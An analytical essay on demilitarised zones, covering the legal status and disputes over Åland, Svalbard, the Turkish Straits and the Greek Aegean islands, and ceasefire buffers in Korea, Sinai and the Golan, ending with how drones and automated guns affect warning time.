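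In a war that affects the Baltic, Finland may also lay mines around the islands to protect their neutrality. If a sudden attack on the islands, or across them towards the mainland, endangers that neutrality, Article 7 obliges Finland to take the measures needed "to check and repulse the aggressor". The drafters expected Finland to fight only briefly, until the other parties could intervene through the League of Nations. The League no longer exists, but all nine of the other parties are now Finland's allies in NATO, so they could help through the alliance instead.

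It is harder to say how early Finland may start defending the islands. A right to repel an attack is worth little if the troops are still on the mainland when the attacker lands. Hannikainen thinks Finland can argue that the threat of a sudden attack is enough to justify acting. Under a Finnish law of 1991, even a war between other states could justify a state of emergency if it might threaten Finland, and the government could then raise military readiness anywhere in the country. Finland also treats its Border Guard on the islands as a civilian service because the guards answer to the interior ministry in peacetime, and no party has objected.

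Hannikainen warns Finland against stretching the text much further and would prefer a new international guarantee. His warning is reasonable, because each liberal reading makes it a little harder for Russia to tell whether Finland has broken the rule. If Finland may send troops whenever it feels threatened, their arrival no longer proves a breach. But in a real crisis, Finland would probably not follow a strict reading that made it wait for the first enemy landing.

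### Åland in the Second World War

Finland and Sweden tried to change the rules before the war. Under their Stockholm Plan of 1939, the southernmost islands would leave the zone permanently. For ten years, Finland could take certain defensive measures in the rest of the zone, and Sweden could send troops if Finland asked. The other parties to the 1921 convention agreed, Britain and France with some conditions. The Soviet Union was not a party but sat on the League's Council, where it vetoed the plan. Sweden then dropped it, and Finland did not want to go on alone.

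When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in the winter of 1939–40, Finland fortified Åland, which a 1921 convention had demilitarised. It informed the other parties to the convention and the League of Nations, and took their silence as consent. The fighting never reached the islands. In October 1940, seven months after imposing a peace treaty on Finland, the Soviet Union obtained a separate treaty that restored demilitarisation. Finland fortified the islands again in 1941, while fighting alongside Germany, and the parties to the 1921 convention again did not react. The armistice of 1944 revived the 1940 treaty, and the peace treaty of 1947 confirmed that the islands would remain demilitarised.

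Finland therefore failed to get permission in advance, when it could have prepared properly, but nobody stopped it once the war had begun. The return to demilitarisation is weaker evidence for emergency clauses than it seems, because Finland removed its defences both times at Soviet insistence, after a war against the Soviet Union had gone badly. It is impossible to know whether a victorious Finland would have left voluntarily, though it would have lost little by leaving, since it had not used the islands as a base for operations.

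### The Russian consulate

Russia now runs the consulate in Mariehamn, the capital of Åland, that monitors demilitarisation under the 1940 treaty. The consulate may request a joint investigation if it suspects a violation, though none has taken place in recent decades, according to The Northern Voices.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Finns have found this arrangement absurd. The Lowy Institute reports that a group of Ålanders protests outside the consulate at five o'clock every afternoon, and that the park opposite is now called Ukraine Place. The prime minister, Petteri Orpo, called the monitoring clause a "historical relic". Finland withdrew its consent for the Russian consulate in Turku from October 2023, but *President and Ministerial Committee on Foreign and Security Policy discuss diplomatic missions*, published by the Office of the President of Finland,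 shows that the leadership waited for a legal analysis of the Mariehamn consulate.

That analysis became the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Report on the special status of Åland under international law* (2023). The report examined whether Finland could end the consulate clause because circumstances had changed or because Russia had broken the treaty. It also examined whether Finland could close the consulate as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful step taken in response to another state's unlawful act. According to The Northern Voices, the report found no legally certain way to denounce or suspend the clause. Finland's leaders decided in November 2023 to take no action, according to the Finnish Government's *President and Ministerial Committee on Foreign and Security Policy discuss situation* (2023).

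The Lowy Institute explains that closing the consulate may breach the whole 1940 treaty if the consulate clause cannot be separated from the rest. The clause could also cover a good deal of spying. Finland tolerates that risk because closing the consulate would give Russia grounds to treat the treaty as broken.

### Svalbard and the meaning of "warlike purposes"

Svalbard's demilitarisation rules take up one sentence, compared with several pages for Åland's. Under Article 9 of the 1920 treaty, quoted in *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones* (Peifer, 2026), Norway undertakes "not to create nor to allow the establishment of any naval base" on the islands and "not to construct any fortification" there. Under the same article, the territories "may never be used for warlike purposes".

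Article 9 of the Svalbard Treaty bans bases, fortifications and the use of the islands for "warlike purposes", but it does not mention soldiers. Norwegian governments have long concluded that it does not rule out all military activity. Norwegian coastguard ships patrol the waters, naval ships call at the islands and military aircraft sometimes land there. Norway keeps foreign forces out as a matter of policy. It also holds that NATO's promise of collective defence covers Svalbard, and that defending the islands against an attack would not be a warlike purpose. Russia interprets "warlike purposes" more broadly and has protested against visits by Norwegian frigates.

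Both readings are possible, since the treaty does not define "warlike" and has no emergency clause. Practice supports Norway's reading, which also fits the whole sentence better, because a ban on every soldier would have made the separate ban on bases unnecessary. Norway's reading also leaves it less tempted to break the rule, because a frigate that is free to visit at any time provides some of the use value of a base.

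Svalbard has also been through a war. A Norwegian force landed in 1942 to hold the islands against Germany, and German battleships shelled the settlements the following year. The Norwegian forces later left without building a permanent base. The Soviet Union, Norway's ally, posed a greater danger to the treaty. In 1944 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Norway to scrap the treaty and share control of the islands, which lie beside the sea route to Murmansk. Norway negotiated but refused in 1947.

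### The argument since Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finnish officers were calling Åland's status outdated long before Finland joined NATO in 2023. In a 1993 article that Hannikainen discusses, Major Mikko Taavitsainen called the islands a military vacuum. He argued that an invader there could land on Finland's west coast and cut most of the country's foreign trade, so Finland would have to keep troops in the west that it needed elsewhere. He asked only for enough preparation to let Finnish troops move quickly around the archipelago, not for large forts. Another Finnish analyst, Anders Gardberg, added that an invader with mobile rockets would not need forts either.

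Russia added to these worries in March 2015 with an exercise in which 30,000 soldiers simulated attacks on Åland, Gotland (Sweden) and Bornholm (Denmark), according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Åland Islands' Significance to Security in the Baltic Sea Region* (2016). After the Finnish election of 2023, some new members of parliament from the winning National Coalition Party wanted the army to train and patrol on the islands and perhaps keep a garrison there, Euronews' *Arming an archipelago* (2023) reported. Ålanders are exempt from conscription, and Atte Kaleva, a critic in the new coalition, accused Åland of "freeriding", according to Monocle's *In the balance*.

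Peifer disagrees with the critics on both military and political grounds. He argues that Finland's existing forces can do most of what a garrison on Åland would do, and that Norwegian and allied forces on the mainland can do most of what bases on Svalbard would do. He adds that abandoning the treaties would give Russia a propaganda victory and antagonise dozens of signatories. It would also suggest that Norway and Finland keep their word only when it suits them, and small states depend more than large ones on being trusted to keep it.

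The value of a garrison on Åland depends mainly on how much warning Finland would have of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1% a year and that losing the islands would do Finland 200 units of harm. If troops sent after a warning would hold the islands 70% of the time and a standing garrison would hold them 90% of the time, the garrison would prevent an average of 0.4 units of harm a year. It would not be worth having if breaking the treaties did 1 unit of harm a year through lost trust and Russian countermoves. But if a surprise attack reduced the 70% to 20%, the garrison would prevent 1.4 units a year, enough to justify it. Peifer's case is therefore strongest if Finland can expect at least a few days' notice, and Taavitsainen's is strongest if it cannot. The example leaves out that a garrison might also make an attack less likely.

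Finland's government agrees with Peifer. The Northern Voices reports that the government believes NATO membership does not affect the islands' status and that the Åland treaties do not conflict with NATO's collective defence clause. The defence agreement between Finland and the United States lists fifteen sites for American use, none of them on Åland. President Alexander Stubb said in March 2026 that he was completely confident that the armed forces, border guard and coastguard could defend the islands in a crisis.

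Tiilikainen predicted something similar in 2006. She expected that if Finland joined NATO, the alliance's military planners would want the restrictions removed and its political leaders would leave them alone. Heinikoski (2020), in *Comparison of Finnish Defence and Foreign Policy Approaches*, studied parliamentary debates and reports from 2004 to 2017 and found a similar division within Finland. Those responsible for foreign policy mostly defended Åland's status as a commitment, while those responsible for defence tended to treat it as a hindrance. For a time, the foreign and defence ministers differed in this way even though they belonged to the same party. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the ministers' different responsibilities rather than from new developments in the Baltic.

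Most Ålanders want to keep the islands' demilitarised status, though Åland has no formal say over it. In a March 2026 survey, 73% were in favour. Polls of mainland Finns have repeatedly found a majority open to ending it, but the best-known of those date from 2022. The islanders' reasons are partly about language, since they speak Swedish, and Hannikainen found that they feared a garrison of Finnish-speaking soldiers would weaken both the language and their autonomy. In a poll from the early 1990s, 46% of islanders thought Finland's chances of defending the islands were poor, while 26% thought they were good.

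On 19 November 2026 the Finnish government proposed letting the state expropriate property on Åland for national security reasons, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026). The defence ministry would authorise each case, but only with the consent of the Government of Åland, and the Åland Parliament must approve the change to the law. The authorities could also refuse a business permit to anyone they judged a security threat. A hostile state could use a harbour or warehouse to prepare an attack without sending soldiers, so the proposal meets part of the defence need while keeping the islands demilitarised.

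### How Turkey got the Straits back

Turkey had a stronger reason than Finland to dislike its restrictions, because they covered the approaches to its largest city. The Straits Convention, signed at Lausanne in 1923, demilitarised both shores of the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, along with islands in the Sea of Marmara and several at the Aegean entrance. Turkey could keep up to 12,000 soldiers in Constantinople, now Istanbul. In return for demilitarising the zone, Turkey received a guarantee that the parties, and in any case Britain, France, Italy and Japan, would respond to any attack there by whatever means the League's Council decided.

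The convention had an emergency clause too. In wartime Turkey could change the demilitarised arrangements, provided it restored them when peace returned. But the clause applied only once war had begun, which left too little time to build forts. In April 1936 Turkey sent the other parties a note asking for a new convention, complaining that the existing one made no provision for a threat of war and that the guarantee had become uncertain. Japan, one of the guarantors, had left the League. Italy, another guarantor, had invaded Abyssinia and was fortifying its islands off the Turkish coast.

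German troops had entered the Rhineland a month earlier without seeking anyone's consent. The contrast helped Turkey, and many of the governments it wrote to were relieved to see a state follow the proper procedure. The conference met at Montreux on 22 June and signed a new convention on 20 July. A protocol let Turkey move forces back into the Straits zone at once.

The other parties had reasons beyond courtesy to agree. Britain wanted Turkey's friendship against Italy in the eastern Mediterranean. Greece, Romania and Yugoslavia had been Turkey's allies in the Balkan Pact since 1934. The Soviet Union wanted foreign navies kept out of the Black Sea, and Turkey could do that better with a fortified shore and the right to restrict passage. Italy, which had the most reason to object, refused to attend the conference and accepted the convention only in 1938.

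The other states had wanted to deny Turkey military use of the Straits because they feared it might close the Straits to them or open them to their enemies. Rules about ships could address that fear directly. The new convention kept the Straits open to merchant ships in peacetime. States without a Black Sea coast could have warships totalling no more than 30,000 tons in that sea, rising to 45,000 if the Soviet fleet grew, and each ship had to leave after 21 days. If Turkey was at war or felt in imminent danger of war, it could decide which warships passed through.

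The Soviet Union had something to gain from treaty revision at Montreux, but no similar exchange is available over Åland at present. Russia's main interest there is keeping the islands free of forces that could threaten St Petersburg and its Baltic fleet, and no rule about shipping would achieve that. In 1939 the Soviet Union could block a revision of the Åland treaty even though all the treaty's parties accepted it.

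### Grounds for release from a treaty

A state that cannot get consent to station troops in a demilitarised area may still claim that the law excuses it. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Once an invasion has begun, this claim is strong even if the treaty has no emergency clause. Many governments would extend the right to an attack that is about to happen. Extending it to a permanent garrison against an attack that may never come is much harder to justify, because nearly every state has a neighbour that might attack one day and could use the same argument to escape its obligations.

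A state can plead changed circumstances to escape a treaty only in narrow cases. Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations that remain under the treaty. In 1973 the International Court of Justice held that new fishing techniques did not meet this standard, although Iceland saw them as a danger to its vital interests.

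Finland used the plea successfully in 1990, when it renounced most of the limits that the 1947 peace treaty had placed on its armed forces. It argued that European security had changed fundamentally, and nobody objected. But the victors had never meant those limits to be permanent, and Germany was shedding similar ones. Finland expressly left the rest of the treaty unchanged, including the article on Åland.

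For Åland, the obstacle to the plea is Article 8 of the 1921 convention, which keeps the convention in force whatever changes in the Baltic. Finland tried to have that article removed during the negotiations. Hannikainen concluded in 1994 that the conditions for release were not met, partly because there was no alarming tension in the region. That reason has since weakened, but not his others, which were that the obligation itself was no heavier than before and that new weapons help the defender as well as the attacker. PISM adds that Finland would have to show that its security was worse than in 1947 and that nobody could have foreseen this, which PISM considers impossible.

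The collapse of the League's guarantee gives Finland a better argument, since the guarantee was part of the bargain. The UN Secretary-General considered a similar question in 1950, when he reviewed the treaties on minorities that the League had overseen. He concluded that most had lapsed, but that Finland still had to respect Åland's autonomy. In 1947 the victors had also confirmed the islands' demilitarisation, knowing that the League was gone.

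Another party's breach can justify suspending or ending a treaty only if it is a breach of that treaty. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1997 in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Russia's invasion of Ukraine violates the UN Charter, not the Åland treaty of 1940. If Russian forces landed on Åland, Finland could cite a breach of the islands' status, but by then it could rely on self-defence.

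*Necessity* excuses a state for breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the duty. Hungary pleaded necessity in the same case, fearing for its water supply, and lost because the danger was too uncertain and it had other ways to respond. The court added that necessity never ends a treaty. The duty returns when the emergency ends, so the plea could cover a wartime deployment but not barracks kept after the war.

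A Finnish general staff officer, Major Daniel Forsell, combined several of these arguments in a thesis completed in late 2025. Under his proposal, as The Northern Voices describes it, Finland would first end the conventions of 1856 and 1921 by agreement with the other signatories. It would then cancel the 1940 treaty on its own and accept the political consequences. PISM had considered whether Finland could instead call the 1940 treaty invalid because the Soviet Union obtained it under threat of force. It found that this argument would not work for the 1947 treaty, because Finland had fought on Germany's side. The foreign ministry's report treats Åland's status as regional custom, which might bind Finland even if every treaty lapsed.

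### The Greek islands in the eastern Aegean

Samos lies less than 2 kilometres from the Turkish coast. Greece keeps troops there and on many of the neighbouring islands, and since the 1960s Turkey has accused it of breaking its treaties. The restrictions on military forces come from three texts, so the two governments argue differently about each group of islands.

| Islands | Restriction | Greece's argument | Turkey's argument |
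|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbos, Chios, Samos and Ikaria | Peace Treaty of Lausanne, 1923: no naval base or fortification, and only locally trained conscripts and police | The treaty limits forces but does not ban them | Greece has far exceeded the limits |
| Limnos and Samothrace | Straits Convention, 1923: full demilitarisation | Montreux replaced the convention in 1936 | Montreux released only Turkey |
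| The Dodecanese, including Rhodes and Kos | Peace treaty with Italy, 1947: the islands "shall remain demilitarised" | Turkey is not a party and cannot invoke the treaty | The ban protects neighbouring states whether or not they signed |

Greece's case for remilitarising its islands is strongest for Limnos and Samothrace. The Montreux convention states that it replaces the 1923 convention, which demilitarised the two islands. Turkey's foreign minister told his parliament in July 1936 that the restrictions on the islands had also ended. Turkey now points out that the protocol on remilitarisation mentions only Turkey. It adds that the great powers forbade Greece to fortify the islands in 1914, and that the 1923 peace treaty confirmed their decision. The minister's statement is awkward for Turkey because he made it when the convention was new and neither government had a reason to distort its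 meaning.

Article 13 of the peace treaty still applies to Lesbos, Chios, Samos and Ikaria, and Greece does not claim otherwise. Greece says it keeps within the article's limits, but whether it does depends on troop numbers and military sites that neither government lets the other inspect. The article also forbids Turkish military aircraft to fly over these islands, and Greece regularly complains that they do. Serious and repeated overflights could in principle entitle Greece to suspend its own obligations under the article, so this is the one case where the plea of another party's breach fits the facts reasonably well. But Greece would have to show that the breach concerned something essential to the bargain, and Turkey would answer that Greece had broken the article first.

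The 1947 treaty uses the same strict definition of demilitarisation that applied to Pantelleria, so a garrison in the Dodecanese is incompatible with its text. Greece argues that Turkey cannot invoke the treaty because a treaty gives no rights to outsiders. Turkey's reply resembles an argument that helped Sweden in the Åland dispute. Sweden had not signed the Åland convention of 1856, but in 1920 a commission of jurists appointed by the League found that every interested state could insist on compliance, because the powers had made the convention in the interest of Europe. Turkey would need to show that the victors of 1947 had a similar aim. Greece denies that they did and adds that the restrictions lost their purpose once Europe had divided into alliances. It notes that they ceased to apply to Pantelleria and Lampedusa.

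Greece also pleads self-defence for all three groups of islands. Turkey landed troops in Cyprus in 1974 and the next year formed an army on its Aegean coast. That army has landing craft. In 1995 the Turkish parliament authorised the use of force if Greece extended its territorial waters in the Aegean. Greece argues that a state facing such a threat need not wait for the first landing. An attacker could reach some of the islands within minutes, so in practice they need permanent defences, and an emergency clause like Åland's would be of little use there.

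That explains why Greece wants the troops, but it does not bring them under Article 51. The garrisons have stood for decades without an attack on the islands, so it is hard to call the threat imminent. A plea of necessity fails for the same reason. The argument from changed circumstances hardly fits the 1923 texts, because Greece and Turkey had just fought a war and both knew they might fight another. Greece's better arguments are about what each treaty still requires and who may enforce it.

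Since 2021 Turkey has gone further and told the United Nations that Greece's sovereignty over the islands depends on their demilitarisation. The treaties give this claim little support. The 1923 treaty confirms Greek sovereignty in one article and restricts forces in another, but does not make sovereignty conditional on those restrictions. The 1947 treaty transferred the Dodecanese to Greece "in full sovereignty". The claim also makes demilitarisation less attractive to Greece, because withdrawing troops would now look like accepting that Turkey has a say over who owns the islands.

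A court is unlikely to settle the matter. Greece's acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction excludes disputes about its national defence measures, and Turkey does not accept that jurisdiction at all. The two governments signed a declaration on friendly relations in December 2023, but it did not change their legal positions. In 2026 Greece still has garrisons on the islands and Turkey still objects to them. Tiilikainen attributes the islands' contested status to the tension between the two neighbours rather than to Greece's membership of NATO. Åland's case supports her view, since it lies between two allies that both want to keep the restrictions.

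## Demilitarised zones along ceasefire lines

After a ceasefire on land, two armies may have as little warning of a new attack as Greece's island garrisons do, so they often withdraw their troops from the ground between them.

### What the strip does

A demilitarised zone gives each side some warning of an attack, but little of that warning comes from the zone's width. An armoured column moving at 20 kilometres an hour would cross the 4-kilometre-wide Korean demilitarised zone in 12 minutes and the 200 kilometres of Sinai between the Suez Canal and Israel in about ten hours. If the defender takes two days to call up its reserves, even the Sinai crossing would not give it enough time.

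The rest of the warning has to come from seeing the attacker prepare, and a demilitarised strip makes preparations easier to recognise. Where two armies face each other across a trench, a tank company moving forward at night may be about to attack or only relieving another company. If the rules ban tanks from the ground between the armies, any tank that enters it is in breach, whatever its crew intends.

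The strip also keeps patrols apart, which matters because the two sides are likely to disagree about where the ceasefire line runs. Bosack notes that a new line usually follows the last battle line and has no markers. The distance makes an accidental shot less likely to hit anyone. Ten days after Thailand and Cambodia agreed a ceasefire in December 2025, an explosion injured a Thai soldier, and Cambodia attributed it to the careless discharge of a weapon.

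None of this requires either side to disarm, and large armies behind the strip may help it last. They do most of the defending, so a position inside the strip would add little, which keeps the use value (u) low. They can also respond to a breach within hours, which keeps the detection lag short. The US Army's Camp Hovey and Camp Casey are about 20 kilometres south of the Korean zone, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korean troops sharpen skills near tense DMZ* (2026), and North Korea has displayed artillery near the border. But artillery can fire over the strip, so Seoul is within range of North Korean guns even if both sides follow the zone's rules.

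### Korea

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 fixed a Military Demarcation Line and required each side to withdraw two kilometres from it (USFK, *Armistice Agreement*). It also set up a Military Armistice Commission to discuss violations (US National Archives, *Korean Armistice Agreement*). The United Nations Command, a US-led force that signed for the southern side, administers the southern half of the demilitarised zone.

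The Korean armistice allowed each side up to 1,000 people at a time in its half of the demilitarised zone for civil administration and relief, including police. A later agreement, listed in the United Nations Command's *UNC Subsequent Agreements* (2018), covered the use of military police as civil police and the weapons they could carry. Armed men have therefore been in the zone from early on, and heavier equipment followed. Both sides built guard posts. South Korea's military estimated in 2020 that the zone contained 380,000 mines (Bahk, *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role*, 2026). South Korean troops laid some of them after the armistice to stop infiltrators. South Korea has also installed remote-controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns (Bosack).

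The Korean zone is not demilitarised by the strict definition in the 1947 treaty with Italy. But it has mostly kept out tanks, artillery and large formations, and neither army has resumed the war across it in 73 years.

In September 2018 the two Koreas signed a new military agreement aimed at actually demilitarising the zone. They disarmed the guards at the truce village of Panmunjom, withdrew eleven guard posts each and stopped live-fire exercises near the line. They also banned drones within 10 kilometres of the line in the west and 15 in the east.

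The flight ban calmed the border, but it also grounded aircraft that South Korea wanted for watching North Korean artillery, so the South lost some warning time. When North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea suspended the ban. The next day North Korea renounced the whole agreement and soon began to rebuild its guard posts. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024, after North Korean balloons had dropped rubbish on its territory. Retaliation was supposed to protect the agreement, but each government answered the other with a larger step, and the agreement ended within seven months.

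President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, has promised to restore the agreement in stages. The UN Command still treats it as invalid and has cited this in refusing to let South Korean government researchers into the zone, according to The Korea Times' *Key gov't-led DMZ projects remain stalled as UNC denies clearance* (2026). The command has no means of removing a fence in the northern half of the zone, although it can keep ecologists out of the southern half.

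North Korea has been building such fences since 2024, after its leader Kim Jong-un declared the two Koreas "two hostile states". Its troops have also cleared land, laid mines and built barriers and military roads along the line. South Korea's military estimated that the land clearing was about 90% complete by August 2026 and expects the troops to finish around 2028.

South Korea's defence ministry calls North Korea's border reinforcement a clear violation of the armistice, but the UN Command disagrees. Bahk's *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity* (2026) describes a fact sheet in which the command accepted fences, road repairs and defensive mines as long as the work stays north of the line and involves no heavy weapons. According to the fact sheet, South Korea had more than 36 road, fence and clearing projects in its own half. A senior official of the command told Stars and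 Stripes (2026) that the command considers whether an activity is defensive or offensive. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's border reinforcement move not violation of armistice* (2026) reports that Bosack, who used to work for the armistice commission, also sees no violation.

The command has a point, since a minefield obstructs an army leaving North Korea as well as one entering it. But its test makes a demilitarised zone much less useful, because it brings back the argument about motives that a full ban avoids. A road built for fencing crews could later carry armoured vehicles. Yoo Ji-hoon, a South Korean defence researcher whom Bahk quotes, warns that the buffer could shrink in practice even if its official width stays the same.

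The two sides also disagree about where the line is. Only about 250 of the original 1,292 markers remain. Joint maintenance ended in 1973, after North Korean troops fired on a South Korean repair party, according to an opinion article in OhmyNews (2026). The line drawn on the armistice map covers a strip about 50 metres wide on the ground, according to the same article. On 21 September 2026, two mines exploded some 10 metres south of the line, within that margin, injuring three South Koreans clearing a patrol route. The UN Command concluded that the mines were North Korean and that the incident violated the armistice. North Korea denied responsibility and threatened to retaliate if South Korean forces attacked its construction troops, according to The Korea Times' *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (2026).

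South Korea detected about 20 North Korean crossings of the military demarcation line in August 2026, 30 in September, 30 in October and 10 in most of November. It fires warning shots when troops cross. Jeong's *North Korean troops cross military demarcation line 40 times since October* (2026) quotes an opposition legislator who concludes that the shots deter very little. The lower November figure may be evidence against his conclusion, or cold weather could have slowed North Korea's building work.

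North Korea seems to want a sealed border that marks the South as a foreign country, and it wrote that border into its constitution in March 2026. It has most reason to fear a general war in response, but nobody is likely to start one over a step as small as a fence. South Korea's military says it has not laid new mines or built similar fortifications in reply.

On 23 October 2026, South Korea proposed what would be the first formal military talks with North Korea in eight years, to verify the military demarcation line and restore military telephone links. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely* (2026) reports that North Korea had ignored a similar proposal the year before and that most observers expected it to refuse this one.

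### Sinai

Israel captured Sinai from Egypt in 1956 and again in 1967, and Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in 1973. Under the 1979 peace treaty, Egypt recovered the whole peninsula but accepted limits on its forces there that become stricter closer to the Israeli border.

| Zone | Location | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the canal | One Egyptian mechanised division, with up to 22,000 soldiers, 230 tanks and 126 field guns |
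| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions, with up to 4,000 soldiers, light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border | International observers and Egyptian civil police |
| D | A narrow strip inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 soldiers and no tanks or artillery |

Only Zone C is demilitarised. The other three zones limit the number of forces, which lets the owner still make some use of the land for defence while making a surprise attack harder. One Egyptian division can help defend the canal, but to invade Israel, Egypt would first have to move most of its army across the canal, and Israel would see it coming. The disadvantage is that numerical limits are harder to verify. A single tank in Zone C is a breach, but to find a breach in Zone A, an observer has to be able to tell 231 tanks from the permitted 230.

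Egypt and Israel had expected the United Nations to supply the observers, but the Soviet Union opposed this in the Security Council. Egypt and Israel instead set up the Multinational Force and Observers with the United States, under a protocol signed on 3 August 1981. It has about 1,200 soldiers and civilians from 13 countries, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), and a New Zealand general took command in December 2026. The force runs checkpoints, patrols Zone C and the border, and checks that both sides keep to the limits.

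The observers stationed in Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel could not stop an army, but they are harder to dismiss than the United Nations peacekeepers who preceded them. In May 1967 Egypt told those peacekeepers to leave, they left, and war followed within three weeks. The treaty therefore ruled out removing the observers at the request of one party.

Egypt later needed eastern Sinai for its defence, but against armed groups rather than Israel. The treaty lets either party request a review of the security arrangements, which the two can change by agreement. When Israel left Gaza in 2005, it agreed to 750 Egyptian border guards along the Gaza boundary. As an insurgency spread in northern Sinai after 2011, Egypt asked to bring in infantry, armour and aircraft, and Israel approved a series of deployments. The observers call these deployments "agreed activities" and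 compare what Egypt has sent with what Israel has accepted.

This procedure resembles an emergency clause that requires the rival's consent. When both governments wanted the same enemy defeated, it gave Egypt legal access to the ground within days. Israel was willing to agree because it worried less about Egyptian soldiers hunting insurgents near its border than about the insurgents. A state could hardly rely on this procedure if it needed the territory to defend itself against the rival whose consent it had to obtain.

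Breaches are also harder for outsiders to judge because the two governments do not publish the details of the agreements. In September 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the Trump administration to press Egypt over its build-up in Sinai. Israeli officials said that Egypt had lengthened runways for fighter jets and dug underground sites that could hold missiles, though they had no evidence that any were there. They also complained that the observers were flying fewer surveillance missions. World Israel News' *Sisi insists Egypt wants peace, while Netanyahu fears military buildup means war* (2026), from a strongly pro-Israeli site, repeats these claims from the American outlet Axios. Egypt replied that its deployments were meant to defend its border.

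The treaty allows Egypt to station only unarmed aircraft in Sinai. The runways matter mainly because, if Egypt decided to break that rule, it could move fighters to within minutes of Israel more quickly. Empty runways are weak evidence of hostile plans, but they reduce the warning time Israel gained in exchange for returning the peninsula.

In October 2026 Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, made the threat behind the arrangement explicit when he said that Egypt does not attack because it knows it would lose Sinai. Egypt dismissed this as an empty threat made for electoral purposes, according to Yeni Şafak's *Egypt rejects Israeli minister's Sinai remarks as 'empty threats'* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reports that President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had promised that the army was ready to defend the country, also repeated that Egypt would keep the treaty.

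Egypt has lost Sinai to Israel twice, so the threat of losing it again is believable. That threat also gives Egypt a reason to want more troops there, which alarms Israel. So far both governments have had more to lose by ending their 1979 peace treaty than by arguing about it, and the treaty has outlasted the war in Gaza that began in 2023.

### The Golan

Israel and Syria separated their armies on the Golan Heights in May 1974, seven months after the October War. Their disengagement agreement created a strip about 75 kilometres long, up to 10 kilometres wide in the centre and only a few hundred metres wide in the far south. Syrian civilians and police could return to it, but the only soldiers allowed there were UN peacekeepers. Within 10 kilometres of the strip, each army could keep no more than 6,000 soldiers, 75 tanks and 36 short-range howitzers. Looser limits applied out to 20 kilometres,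 and anti-aircraft missiles had to stay at least 25 kilometres back.

For decades, Israel and Syria could each expect the other to respond quickly to a breach on the Golan. In 1982 their forces fought a large battle in Lebanon but did not extend it to the Golan. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation deterred both sides, because they were already fighting each other and the heights overlook land that both wanted to defend.

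This balance disappeared on 8 December 2024, when rebels took Damascus, President Bashar al-Assad fled and Syrian soldiers abandoned their posts. Israeli troops entered the strip the same day and occupied the Syrian summit of Mount Hermon. Netanyahu argued that the 1974 agreement had collapsed because the Syrian army had left its positions. He called the deployment temporary and said Israel would not let hostile forces establish themselves on its border. The United Nations said the deployment violated the agreement.

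Israel mainly needed to keep others out of the strip. It saw a real chance that an armed group would get there first, and moving in before one did carried almost no risk because no Syrian army was left to respond. In the following days, Israeli aircraft also destroyed many of the heavy weapons that a new Syrian government could have inherited.

Israel's entry into the buffer zone could plausibly be justified as an emergency measure. That justification has weakened because Syria has a government again, which has reaffirmed its commitment to the 1974 agreement and asked Israel to leave. Israel can answer that a promise from a new government with a weak army doesn't stop raids by groups it can't control. But this argument would justify staying for as long as Syria is weak, and Israel has helped to keep Syria's army weak.

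In October 2026 Egypt also demanded that Israel withdraw, after Israel resumed excavation near Quneitra under a project called "Sufa 53". Yeni Şafak's *Egypt demands Israeli withdrawal from Syria over 'flagrant violations'* (2026) dates the project's start to mid-2022, more than two years before Assad fell. If that date is right, his fall cannot explain all of Israel's works there. The demilitarised regime has not yet failed permanently, because Israel could still leave, but Israeli engineers were still digging there twenty-two months after a temporary entry.

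### Drones, cameras and warning time

Drones and cameras can lengthen the warning that a strip provides by watching roads and depots far behind the line, so a defender may learn of an attack while the other side is still loading its trucks. Bosack adds that drones can fly over mines and landslides, that software can search camera footage without tiring, and that both let an army keep fewer soldiers close to the enemy.

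Armed drones reduce the warning that a demilitarised zone gives. A small drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a 4-kilometre zone in four minutes and needs no massed troops behind it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, May 19, 2026* (2026) predicts that Korea's mountains will change how armies use drones there without making the drones much less effective. Drones also make it dangerous to mass tanks near a front. A zone may therefore come to give good warning of massed tank attacks, which are becoming rarer, but almost none of the increasingly common drone attacks.

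South Korea wants to use the new technology partly because its army is shrinking along with its population. Its plan has three phases. In the first, drones, robots and remotely controlled guns join the soldiers in the zone. In the second, fewer soldiers stay there and the rest operate the machines from a centre in the rear. In the third, the machines run on their own and people step in only when something goes wrong. Bosack sets out five dilemmas that the plan does not directly address.

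The legal problem is that the 1953 Korean armistice makes no provision for uncrewed systems. One side may consider anything the text does not forbid lawful, while the other accepts only what it expressly allows. Such disagreements can end an agreement quickly. In November 2025, after a mine blast at the border, Thailand reported a Cambodian violation of the two countries' peace accord and suspended its own obligations the same day.

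Letting a machine decide when to fire also poses a moral dilemma. People sometimes defect across the Korean zone, and North Korean soldiers work there with axes and other tools that can look like small arms on a thermal camera. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system records 1,000 harmless movements a day and wrongly flags one of them. There was about one real crossing a day in September 2026, so about half the alarms would be false. That is tolerable if a soldier checks the picture, but not if a gun fires automatically.

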